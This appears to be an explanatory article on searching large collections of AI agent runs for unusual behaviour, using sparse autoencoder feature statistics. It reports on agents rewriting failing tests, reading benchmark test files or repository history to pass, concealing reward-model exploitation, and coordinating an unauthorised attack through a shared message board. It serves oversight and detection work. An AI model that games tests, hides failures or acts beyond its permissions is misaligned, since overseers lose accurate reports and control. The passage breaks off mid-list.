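# Finding unusual agent runs in a large collection by comparing internal feature statistics

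## What the search looks for and what it works with

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes some text, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or runs out of budget. Companies and evaluators run agents many thousands of times in testing, training and use, and they keep a record of each attempt but read very few of them. One way to choose which records to read is to use a sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, to list the concepts that occur in each record, and then look for records whose lists differ from the others.

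A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory or a transcript, is the full record of one attempt at one task: messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The *corpus* is the whole collection of runs. In evaluations, a run usually also has a pass or fail score and metadata such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*).

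Individual runs and collections of runs have both become large. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt at a machine-learning research task that came to almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 public runs for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. A run's final score doesn't show abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to game the test. In the *AgentSpy* (2026) experiments, for instance, agents on six tasks read the benchmark's test files, in one case before writing any solution.

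### An invented corpus, and what reading a sample of it finds

In this invented example, a team has 10,000 runs of a coding agent, each with about 40,000 tokens written by the agent, or about 400 million tokens in all. Automatic tests passed 7,000 of the runs and failed 3,000. In 20 of the passing runs, the agent could not make its code satisfy a failing test, so it rewrote the test. The team isn't looking for this behaviour because nobody has thought of it.

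Suppose that the team reads 300 runs at random. Each of the 20 has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, and the chance that all of them do is

$$P(\text{miss all 20}) = \binom{9980}{300} \Big/ \binom{10000}{300} \approx 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

So the team will probably not come across any of the 20 runs. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one, it has to read about 1,390 runs, the value of $n$ at which $(1 - n/10000)^{20}$ falls to 0.05. A run of 40,000 tokens, very roughly 30,000 words, takes a person two hours to read, so 1,390 runs take more than a year of full-time work. On average, they would include fewer than three of the 20, and the reader would still have to notice what is wrong with them.

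Better sampling helps a little. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing from each score category and looking at runs that came close to a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. If the team reads 300 runs drawn only from those that passed, the chance of missing every unusual run falls from 54% to about 42%. A team debugging its agent would naturally start with failed runs, but it would find none there. Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare categories, but someone has to name a category before the team can oversample it.

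The same difficulty affects the obvious alternative, an *LLM judge*, which is a language model that reads every run and decides whether it shows a stated property. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) gave a judge (Claude Opus 4.6) a case in which an agent had used the command `git log` to find the correct answer in a repository's history. The judge called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit. This is one case with one judge, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the weakness will last. Still, a team would be unwise to rely on a judge to report a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it.

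### Activations, features and labels

As a language model processes text, it computes a vector called the *activation*, typically several thousand numbers long, for each token at each layer. The activation holds a good deal of information about the token and its context, but this information is hard to interpret because single positions in the vector tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few items, called *features*, from a large dictionary.

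It has two halves. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes a value for each feature $i$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and a feature *fires* on a token when its value is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It multiplies each feature's value by that feature's own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

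$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every feature in use. Without the penalty, the network could spread each activation over thousands of features, none of which would need to mean anything. The penalty includes the length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$ because the network could otherwise make it almost zero by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest values on each token. Both designs assume that a large body of text covers very many concepts while any single piece of it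 contains only a few, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*.

In another invented example, the token is the number that an agent types into a test to replace the old expected result. Its activation has only four entries, (2.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5). The constant vector is zero, and three features fire.

| Feature label | Value | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
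| Replacing an expected value | 1.0 | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Python syntax | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) |

The contributions add up to (2.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5). The squared error from the true activation is 0.02, and the penalty is 3.5 times $\lambda$. Every other feature in the dictionary stays at zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The features don't capture the rest. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The live features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for errors in code and for deception. Many of these respond to a concept in the abstract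 as well as to instances of it. For example, one feature fires both on code with a security hole and on a discussion of security holes. This makes it harder to search agent runs, because an agent that warns against a shortcut and an agent that takes it may look alike in their features.

Training gives each feature a number but no name. A *feature label* is a short description added afterwards, usually by another language model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use labels produced by showing a language model 10 phrases on which the feature fires and 10 on which it does not, and asking what the firing phrases share. One can check a label by having a model mark new texts for the stated concept and measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's values. Labels can still mislead. When the same project compared texts in an "organized"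 tone with the originals, the top feature had a label about question-and-answer transitions in educational content. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* concludes from such cases that one has to look at the texts themselves.

The dictionary in that project has 65,536 features, the same size assumed for the invented corpus, and Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of them. They suspect the other labels are missing because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, chose to remove many harmful features. If so, the missing labels probably include some that would be useful in a search for misbehaviour.

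An SAE works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, but that model can process text from any source. Jiang and colleagues feed finished documents to Llama 3.3 70B, whichever model wrote them, and record which features fire. A model used this way is called a *reader model*. It makes runs by closed commercial agents searchable, but the features describe the text as the reader represents it and are not direct evidence of what happened inside the agent that wrote it. On average 121 features fire per token in this dictionary, so a run of 40,000 tokens yields nearly 5 million non-zero values, which an analyst has to reduce to one number per feature (*pooling*) before comparing runs.

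Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. SAEs have a poor record at the first task. They cite a comparison over 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. This is unsurprising because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. Once the hypothetical team knows about test rewriting, it should write a rule that catches edits to test files. The argument for SAE features applies earlier, when the team needs a long list of candidate concepts without having to think them up for this search.

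### Three senses of "unusual"

The survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) defines an anomaly as an observation that "significantly deviates from some concept of normality". At least three such concepts apply to agent runs, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

A run may be **rare in the corpus**, meaning unusual compared with all 10,000 runs. To find such runs, the search counts how many runs each feature fires in, then picks out the runs with features that hardly any other run has, or with an extreme value on a common feature. The 20 runs are rare, at 0.2% of the corpus, but whether the count reveals them depends on the dictionary. A feature specific to weakening a test would reveal them, but a feature for editing tests in general would not, because coding agents often edit tests for legitimate reasons.

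A behaviour may also be **more common in one set of runs than in another**, without being rare overall. Zhong and colleagues search for behaviours that are unusual in this sense and deliberately set global rarity aside. When they compared several models on Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a repository and asks the agent to rewrite it, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for its use of the repository's history. The history still contained the removed code, and the agent was copying it. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Zhong and colleagues compared summaries of single actions, but a search can make the same kind of comparison with features. It can compute each feature's *run frequency*, the share of runs in which the feature fires, and compare that share between two models, between stages of training, or between successful runs and failed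 or flagged ones. In the invented corpus, test rewriting occurs in 0.29% of passing runs and in no failing runs, which is a small difference to find among 65,536 features.

The third sense covers runs that are **ordinary step by step but odd as a combination**. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, when any one of the withdrawals would be normal. This is called a collective anomaly, and the same survey warns that some methods for finding odd single points miss it. Test rewriting fits the description fairly well. A good coding agent opens test files, changes lines, runs tests and reports success. These steps are a problem when they occur together after a failure, with no repair to the code. Such runs can be found by looking for features that rarely fire in the same run, or by clustering whole runs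 by their features and inspecting the small groups.

### Patterns that no single run shows

Sometimes runs are odd only when taken together. An agent that rewrites a test in one run might be fairly correcting a faulty test, and a reader would probably let it go. Twenty runs in which the agent rewrites a test and then passes it are more suspicious.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case from chat logs. A system that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but coordinating across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

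The most striking example among agents so far is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents with separately assigned tasks shared an unauthorised message board. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an independent investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 agents joining the attack. Many of those runs would have alarmed a reader on their own, but someone reading a single run could not tell how many agents were using the board.

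Conversely, methods that need many examples of a behaviour can miss one that appears in a single run. Tamkin and colleagues say their system is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and Zhong and colleagues expect that a behaviour confined to one run may form no visible cluster. To find such a case, the analyst still has to rely on rarity and extreme values.

### Unusual runs and bad runs

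None of the three senses implies a judgment of right or wrong. An agent may stand out because it debugs differently or because its task involved an obscure file format. Most of what such a search finds will probably be harmless differences like these, and Zhong and colleagues leave a human reviewer to decide which differences matter.

The reverse error, missing bad behaviour because it is common, is easier to overlook. Comparing sets won't reveal a behaviour that is equally frequent in all of them, and searching for rare runs won't reveal one that is frequent everywhere. If the invented agent had rewritten tests in 6,000 of its 7,000 passing runs, the 1,000 that passed without rewritten tests would look unusual. Reading ten runs at random would expose this at once, so the team should do that before computing anything.

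## Turn each run into one row of feature values

To compare 10,000 runs, the team needs the same measurements for each one. The reader model and pooling turn the corpus into a table with 10,000 rows, one per run, and 65,536 columns, one per feature. Every choice in this process discards some information that later comparisons of rows cannot recover.

### The agent's own model or a separate reader

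A team that has the agent's weights can replay each run through the model and roughly reproduce the activations it had when it wrote the text. These activations may contain information that the agent never wrote down, for example that a step failed when the next message reports success. Without the weights, the team needs a different model to read the text, and that model's activations can reflect only what the text implies.

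Many teams have to compute features with a different model from the one that produced the runs, because they can't access the original model's weights. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected runs from nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whose weights are not public. The team replayed the runs through one open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained classifiers on its activations to detect deceptive reports.

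Some evidence favours using the agent's own model. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tests whether the models that choose an agent's next step can tell that the last step had no effect. On phone tasks, the failure shows only indirectly, in long descriptions of the screen. A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on these tasks, while a classifier that saw only the text had 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random failed step above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The activations evidently held more than a simple classifier could get from the text, but the comparison doesn't rule out that another large model could work out the same thing from the same screens.

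Two papers give reason to doubt that the advantage is general. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that when models write out their answers, a baseline with 10 features of the visible text matches or beats probes on the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods in which one model describes another's activations in words. On existing tests, the describing model gained little from the activations beyond what it could get from the other model's input text. In the 20 invented runs, the edit to the test also appears in the text. A separate reader therefore seems good enough for a first search of a corpus.

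If the agent is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the available SAE was usually trained on the original and may not fit the fine-tuned version as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how well probes for a text's authorship transfer between models before and after such training. At positions where the model reads text, the probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth (d′ is the distance between two classes in standard deviations). They transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. If SAE features behave like these probes, the original model's SAE will work on most of a run but be least reliable where reliability matters most, at the positions where the agent decides what to do.

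### Layer and dictionary size

The usual advice is to use a layer near the middle of the network. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because earlier work found that middle layers hold the most meaningful features. The exact layer may not matter much. When they added features from two other layers and two smaller models, the share of their hypotheses that passed an automated check rose only from 90% to 94%. But those hypotheses were about broad changes during training, so the result is only weak evidence about rare misbehaviour.

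A larger dictionary tends to split general features into more specific ones, such as the feature the hypothetical team needs for weakening a test. Specific features can also lead to feature absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. The count for the general feature is then too low, and the error isn't visible in the table. Jiang and colleagues list feature absorption among the weaknesses of their method.

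The SAE's training data may matter as much as its size. When Jiang and colleagues searched six text collections for stated properties, their SAE's features worked better on chat responses and reasoning traces, which resemble its chat training data, than on abstracts and stories. An SAE dictionary trained on chat may have few features for error logs or code changes, while most features of one trained on raw agent logs could describe tool output. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) addresses a similar imbalance. Most of the robot model's activations belong to patches of camera images, so its dictionary has several times as many features as the activation has dimensions, to leave some for words and actions.

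### Cutting long runs into windows

An agent run is often longer than a reader model or its SAE can handle. Jiang and colleagues kept to documents under 2,048 tokens because their interface accepted no more. For longer runs, the analyst splits the text into overlapping windows. Yan and colleagues used windows of 1,024 tokens, starting a new one every 512 tokens.

Without the overlap, the first tokens of each window would have almost no context, and the reader would often misinterpret them. With it, every token after the first 512 appears in two windows and has at least 512 tokens before it in the earlier one. The analyst should keep only the value from the earlier window, because otherwise almost every firing counts twice. The overlap also makes the reader process the text twice. If instructions and tool results add 60,000 tokens to each invented run, the corpus has 1 billion tokens and the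 reader has to process about 2 billion.

Windows also limit which concepts a reader model can detect. Suppose a test fails, the agent spends 5,000 tokens on attempted repairs, and then it changes the test's expected value. A 1,024-token window around that change shows only the agent updating a test, which is normal work. A feature for hiding a failure is unlikely to fire because the failure is outside the window. Longer windows would help, but they would be less like the texts the reader's SAE was trained on. The team could also prepend the task description and the latest test result to each window, but it would then have to exclude those tokens from the counts.

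### Which tokens count

The reader needs the whole text for context, but the table can count features from only some of the tokens, selected by a *mask*. Yan et al. and Zhang et al. both count only the tokens the agent wrote, leaving out instructions and tool results.

Tool results describe the task more than the agent. If an agent opens a file of 3,000 lines of tests, features for software tests fire thousands of times no matter what the agent does next. How similar two runs look will then depend on whether they used the same repository. Masking tool results reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because agents also copy file contents and error messages into their own text.

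Masking out tool results can also hide important evidence, such as an instruction planted in a web page or an error message that contradicts the agent's later claim of success. A sensible compromise is to compute two rows per run, one for the agent's tokens and one for the tool results, and to compare each type separately across runs. Markers that only structure the transcript belong in neither row. Jiang and colleagues, for example, tell their labelling model to ignore feature firings on the marker that ends a text.

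### Four ways to pool

Let $A$ be the set of $n$ tokens that count in a run, and $f_i(t)$ the value of feature $i$ on token $t$. The common ways to reduce these values to one number are

$$\text{maximum: } M_i = \max_{t \in A} f_i(t), \qquad \text{sum: } S_i = \sum_{t \in A} f_i(t), \qquad \text{mean: } S_i / n,$$

and binary, which is 1 if $M_i > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Here is what they give for three features in one invented run of 40,000 tokens.

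| Feature label | Firings | Binary | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 4,000 tokens at 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 8,000 | 0.2 |
| Replacing an expected value | 4 tokens at 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 | 24 | 0.0006 |
| Poetry | 1 token at 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0000075 |

Binary pooling makes the three features look the same, although the third is probably noise. The maximum highlights the short, strong event, but it ignores repetition, and a single odd token can determine its value. The sum captures repeated weak firings but can't distinguish them from a few strong ones. The mean adjusts for run length but dilutes brief events.

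Dilution does little harm to a feature that is otherwise silent, since a mean of 0.0006 still stands out when the mean in other runs is zero. It matters more when the feature also fires weakly on many other tokens. If "replacing an expected value" fired at 0.5 on 1% of all tokens, that would add 200 to the sum, and the 24 from the real event would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. The maximum would still rise from 0.5 to 6.

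These effects can be large. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts that placed the request among whole repositories of harmless code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. Probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed almost no long attacks, but some falsely flagged up to 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that takes the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. Unlike SAE features, these probes learned from labelled examples, but pooling over a long text poses the same problem for both, so a rolling average seems worth trying on features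 too.

Other comparisons disagree about which method is best:

- *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search documents, finds the sum slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because the maximum discards repeated weaker firings.
- In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which pools a model's activations to detect environmental, social and governance content, the maximum did best on two of the three tasks. Using only the last token did best on the environmental one.
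- *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) gets better classifiers from features that it sums and then reduces to fired or not fired than from hidden states or word counts.

None of these tasks involved finding a few odd runs among thousands. Yan and colleagues computed all four versions and kept them because different kinds of features stood out in each. The most efficient way to do this is to store each feature's number of firings, maximum and sum. The binary value and the mean can be calculated from these and the run's length.

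### The effect of run length

Long runs contain more features than short ones even if the agent behaves in the same way. If a feature fires by chance on a share $p$ of tokens, it appears at least once in a run of $n$ tokens with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}.$$

A feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would appear at least once in about 5% of runs of 5,000 tokens and 39% of runs of 50,000. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, partly because hard tasks take more steps. If the invented passing runs had 30,000 tokens each and the failed runs 63,000, the feature would appear in 26% of the passing runs and 47% of the failed ones. An analyst could easily mistake this effect of length for a sign of failure.

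Binary values are also less informative for long runs. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 appears in 18% of 2,000-token texts but in 98% of 40,000-token runs, so its presence does almost nothing to distinguish one long run from another. Jiang and colleagues had good results with binary values, but on short documents.

One remedy is to divide the number of firings by the run's length. This works well for features that fire often, but for rare features it makes short runs look unusual instead. A single stray firing in 5,000 tokens is a rate of 20 per 100,000, twenty times the true rate in the example, so a list of the highest rates will fill up with short runs. The rate also understates one-time events in long runs. If two agents each rewrite one test, the agent with the longer run gets a lower rate, even though both did the same thing.

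Another remedy is to count a feature as present only if it fires at least a set number of times. The result below is for the feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000, assuming its firings are independent.

| Minimum firings | Runs of 5,000 tokens | Runs of 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 1.4% |

The difference shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 1.4, which removes most of the false leads from a list sorted by difference. A list sorted by ratio gets worse, because the ratio grows from 8 to about 700. Real firings also aren't independent. One unusual word may consist of three tokens and pass the threshold on its own, so it is safer to count firings in separate parts of the run. Any write-up should state the exact minimum. Jiang and colleagues require more than one firing token in their main text but at least one in their appendix.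 The same rare feature would count as present in 6% of 40,000-token runs under the first rule and 33% under the second.

The most direct remedy is for the team to sort runs into length bands and compare passing with failed runs within each band. Some runs will have no counterpart and drop out. Matching can also remove a real difference. If an agent rewrites tests only after a long struggle, those runs will be long, and their length is part of what distinguishes them. It therefore makes sense to look at the unmatched comparison first, then check whether its leading features still separate passing from failed runs within the bands.

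### A study in which the choice of tokens decided the result

In a 2026 forum study, an independent researcher compared 3,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one concealed an objective and the other admitted it. The researcher used a version of Llama 3.3 70B released by Anthropic and collaborators. This version had learned to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers and to hide this when questioned. The researcher ran each answer through the model separately, averaged the layer 50 activations over the answer's tokens, and encoded the average with the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used.

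With so many features, some will differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 65,536, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. In the study, 43 features had p-values below that threshold. When the researcher pooled the whole conversation instead of the answer alone, the effect disappeared.

Dilution is the obvious explanation, because the two conversations in a pair have the same prompt, and adding the same tokens to both averages brings them closer together. But in the control, the model also read the answer with the prompt in front of it, which could also have affected the result. The published code cuts its input at 512 tokens. If the control used the same limit, it may have lost the ends of some conversations, where the answers are.

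The study also averaged before applying the SAE, whereas mean pooling averages the feature values afterwards. Suppose that before the ReLU a feature has the value 10 on one token and −1 on 99 others. Mean pooling gives 0.1, but averaging first gives −0.89, which the ReLU turns into zero. Losing features this way may be why only 54 had a p-value below 0.001. If all 65,536 features had been active, about 66 would have fallen below that threshold by chance.

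The researcher then ran the same answers through the original Llama model, which had not had the extra training. In effect, this compares the agent's own model with a separate model given the same text.

| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 53054, praise for the question followed by evasion | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
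| 6725, stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |

The original model showed half of the largest difference and almost none of the other two. A separate model reading the answers would therefore have picked up their evasive tone, which is in the text, but missed much of the rest. This is the most direct evidence here for using the agent's own model, but it is weaker than it looks because the pairs appear to come from the data that taught the model to conceal. The model may simply have responded differently to answers it had learned to prefer.

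The study describes paired tests, but its code uses a test for unrelated groups, as the researcher later acknowledged. One of the five features it lists as significant also has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which does not pass the threshold. For both reasons, the number 43 is uncertain. Readers can easily check whether the choice of tokens matters in their own corpus by pooling over the agent's text alone, then over all the text, and seeing whether the leading features change.

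### What to store

Reading the corpus is the slowest step, so it is worth storing enough the first time to avoid a second reading. The forum study needed 30 to 40 minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, to read 7,146 answers of at most 512 tokens each. At that speed, the 2 billion tokens of the invented corpus would take at least eleven days, although the study's code handled one answer at a time and processing in batches would be much faster. Stored features also reduce the computation needed for repeated comparisons. When Jiang and colleagues compared several models, their method used 3.5 million tokens, while two methods that had a language model reread the responses for each comparison used 25.3 and 27.5 million.

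The table itself is small. With 4 bytes per number, it takes

$$10{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ GB},$$

or about 7.9 GB for the number of firings, the maximum and the sum together. Keeping the 100 strongest features of every token, as Yan and colleagues did, is much more expensive. For the 400 million agent-written tokens, it means 40 billion pairs of a feature number and a value. At 4 to 8 bytes per pair, they fill 160 to 320 GB. Even this is incomplete, because more than 100 features fire on an average token. The limit cuts off the weakest firings and makes the sums too low.

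A team that keeps only the table loses the order of events. One agent may change a test, see it fail and then repair the code, which is a normal way to work. Another may fail to repair the code and then change the test. Both runs can produce nearly the same row. The table also omits where each feature fired, which can affect what the feature means. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* keeps positions separate because a feature that fires where the robot model writes its next action means something different from the same feature firing on a patch of the camera image. Similarly, in an agent run, a feature for deleting files has a different meaning in a plan than in a command.

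The most serious loss is the location of the text that produced each value. When a value is high, the team has to read a run of 40,000 tokens with no hint where to look. To fix this, the team can keep the original transcripts and store the position of each feature's strongest firing in each run, which takes only another 2.6 GB. A person can then open the run at the right place. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they cut out passages of 250 tokens around strong firings to show to judges.

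To recover the order of events, the team can keep a separate row for each 512-token stretch of a run. This would take about 200 GB for all features, or 1.6 GB for 500 features picked out by a first comparison. To get the values for those 500, the team has to read the corpus again unless it has kept the values for every token.

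## Compare how often features fire in two sets of runs

With one row per run, the team can split the rows into two sets and look for features that fire in a larger share of runs in one set than in the other. The sets may come from two models, two checkpoints (saved versions) of one model, two system prompts or two time periods. Two research teams have tested this kind of comparison on chat answers and solutions to coding problems, but not on agent runs.

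Comparing the models' internals instead of their texts requires a different tool. One example is the crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which learns a shared dictionary for both models' activations.

### From two frequencies to a hypothesis

If a feature $i$ fires in $k_{\text{new}}$ of $n_{\text{new}}$ runs in one set and in $k_{\text{old}}$ of $n_{\text{old}}$ runs in the other, the difference in run frequency is

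$$D_i = \frac{k_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}}} - \frac{k_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues sort the features by this number. When they have more than two sets, they choose one as the target and subtract each feature's highest frequency in any other set from its frequency in the target. A feature then scores high only if it fires more often in the target than in every other set, so the ranking misses a trait that is just as common in even one other set.

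The sorted list is hard to use because some labels are wrong and many features respond to nearly the same text. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep at most 200 features, all with a difference of more than 3 percentage points, and use a language model to write a new label for each. They then prompt the model to condense the features into at most 10 hypotheses, such as "this response asks for more context". For each feature, the prompt includes a description, a text with the tokens on which the feature fires marked, and a text on which it doesn't fire. The prompt also instructs the model to ignore any feature whose description doesn't fit the marked tokens.

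An LLM judge then checks every response for the stated property. Jiang and colleagues report the difference between the judge's two frequencies, not the feature's own $D_i$, and count a hypothesis as valid if that difference exceeds 1 point. This protects against bad labels, because a wrong label makes the judge check for the wrong property, and it will usually find no difference.

### Tests with a known answer

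To check that the top of the list is meaningful, Jiang and colleagues compared texts that differed in known ways. In one test, they compared film descriptions labeled with each genre to 500 descriptions from outside that genre. In the other, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chat responses in 13 tones, and they compared the rewrites in each tone with the originals. GPT-5 then rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

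The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For action films, the top feature's label was about action plots and dramatic confrontations, and it scored 1. The label for romance was about "will they/won't they" stories and scored 0.5, and the label for musicals was about constructing a creative scenario and scored 0.

As a baseline, the researchers gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference. It scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, so a team looking for a difference this obvious may as well ask a language model. Finding these differences is also easier than finding misbehaviour, because nearly every text in the rewritten set has the new tone, whereas the invented agent rewrites a test in one run out of 500.

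### Differences between models, prompts and dates

The more realistic experiments had no known answer. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 chat prompts to ten models and looked for what set each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from the other nine. They compared the SAE method with two that used only language models. Both had a model read the answers to each prompt side by side and list the differences. One method then summarised the lists in batches, and the other sorted the differences into 10 clusters and described each cluster.

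According to the judge, the share of answers offering further help was 46.3 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for GPT-5, the next highest model, and the share asking for missing context was 45.6 points higher. The clustering method also found the first habit, with a difference of 46.1 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the SAE method found broken special characters, which were 35.4 points more common than in any other model and which neither of the language-model methods reported. Those two methods both found that the model tended to add a short summary section (16.6 and 16.8 points), while the SAE method produced only a vaguer hypothesis with a difference of 2.6 points. An analyst would want to check the broken characters before attributing them to the model, since a fault in saving the text could also produce them.

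Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated raised the share of its solutions that restated the aim of a coding problem by 23.4 percentage points, compared with no system prompt. This alone doesn't show that the model behaves differently under test, because telling it that it was deployed in production also made its answers more structured, with step-by-step breakdowns up by 18.2 points. Perhaps any system prompt would have had a similar effect. A team that compares runs before and after a prompt change should therefore include a third set with an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

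Jiang and colleagues gave the same prompts to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and looked for features that became more frequent with each generation. Discussion of trade-offs became steadily more common, and personalised offers to follow up appeared with GPT-4.1.

Using the same prompts in both sets matters a great deal, but logs from two different months usually contain different prompts. Suppose 10% of the runs in one month are about web pages, and 15% in the next. If a feature fires in exactly those runs, its firing rate will rise by 5 percentage points even if the agent hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by comparing only runs on the same tasks, or by computing the difference for each kind of task and averaging the results with fixed weights. If one checkpoint produces longer runs, the team should also compare runs within the same length band.

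All these texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens. The agent-written part of an invented run is about 20 times as long, so the team would also need to set a minimum number of firings.

### A stronger method without features

Jiang and colleagues' language-model baselines were fairly simple, and a better one might have done as well as the features. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) built one in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model again lists the differences between two answers to the same prompt, but the researchers then replace the models' names with a neutral placeholder, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same cluster. The clustering algorithm also determines the number of clusters, which Jiang and colleagues had fixed at 10. The researchers discard any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model, and a language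 model turns each remaining cluster into one hypothesis.

Kempf and colleagues also changed the SAE method by giving the reader model the prompt as well as the response, and pooling over the response tokens only. Jiang and colleagues had shown it only the responses, but "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. Kempf and colleagues asked for 40 hypotheses instead of 10, to match the other method's output, and had a language model make the phrasing more uniform so that the judge wouldn't favour one style.

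Both methods worked from answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For scoring, the researchers used another 500 prompts that neither method had seen. The judge saw two answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and decided which showed the stated behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. This gives two numbers for each hypothesis $h$. The frequency $f(h)$ is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers, and the accuracy $\text{acc}(h)$ is the share of those choices that named the expected model. The difference that Jiang and colleagues report combines the two:

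$$\text{difference} = f(h) \times \big(2\,\text{acc}(h) - 1\big).$$

A behaviour that applies to 10% of prompts and always points to the right model has a difference of 0.1. So does one that applies to every prompt and points to the right model 55% of the time. The first is far more useful in a search for rare misbehaviour, but the difference alone doesn't distinguish them.

Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction. On the abstraction scale, 1 means a pattern of single tokens and 5 means a general way of behaving. The fifth measure was the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.

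The researchers compared three pairs of models:

- Qwen 2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice
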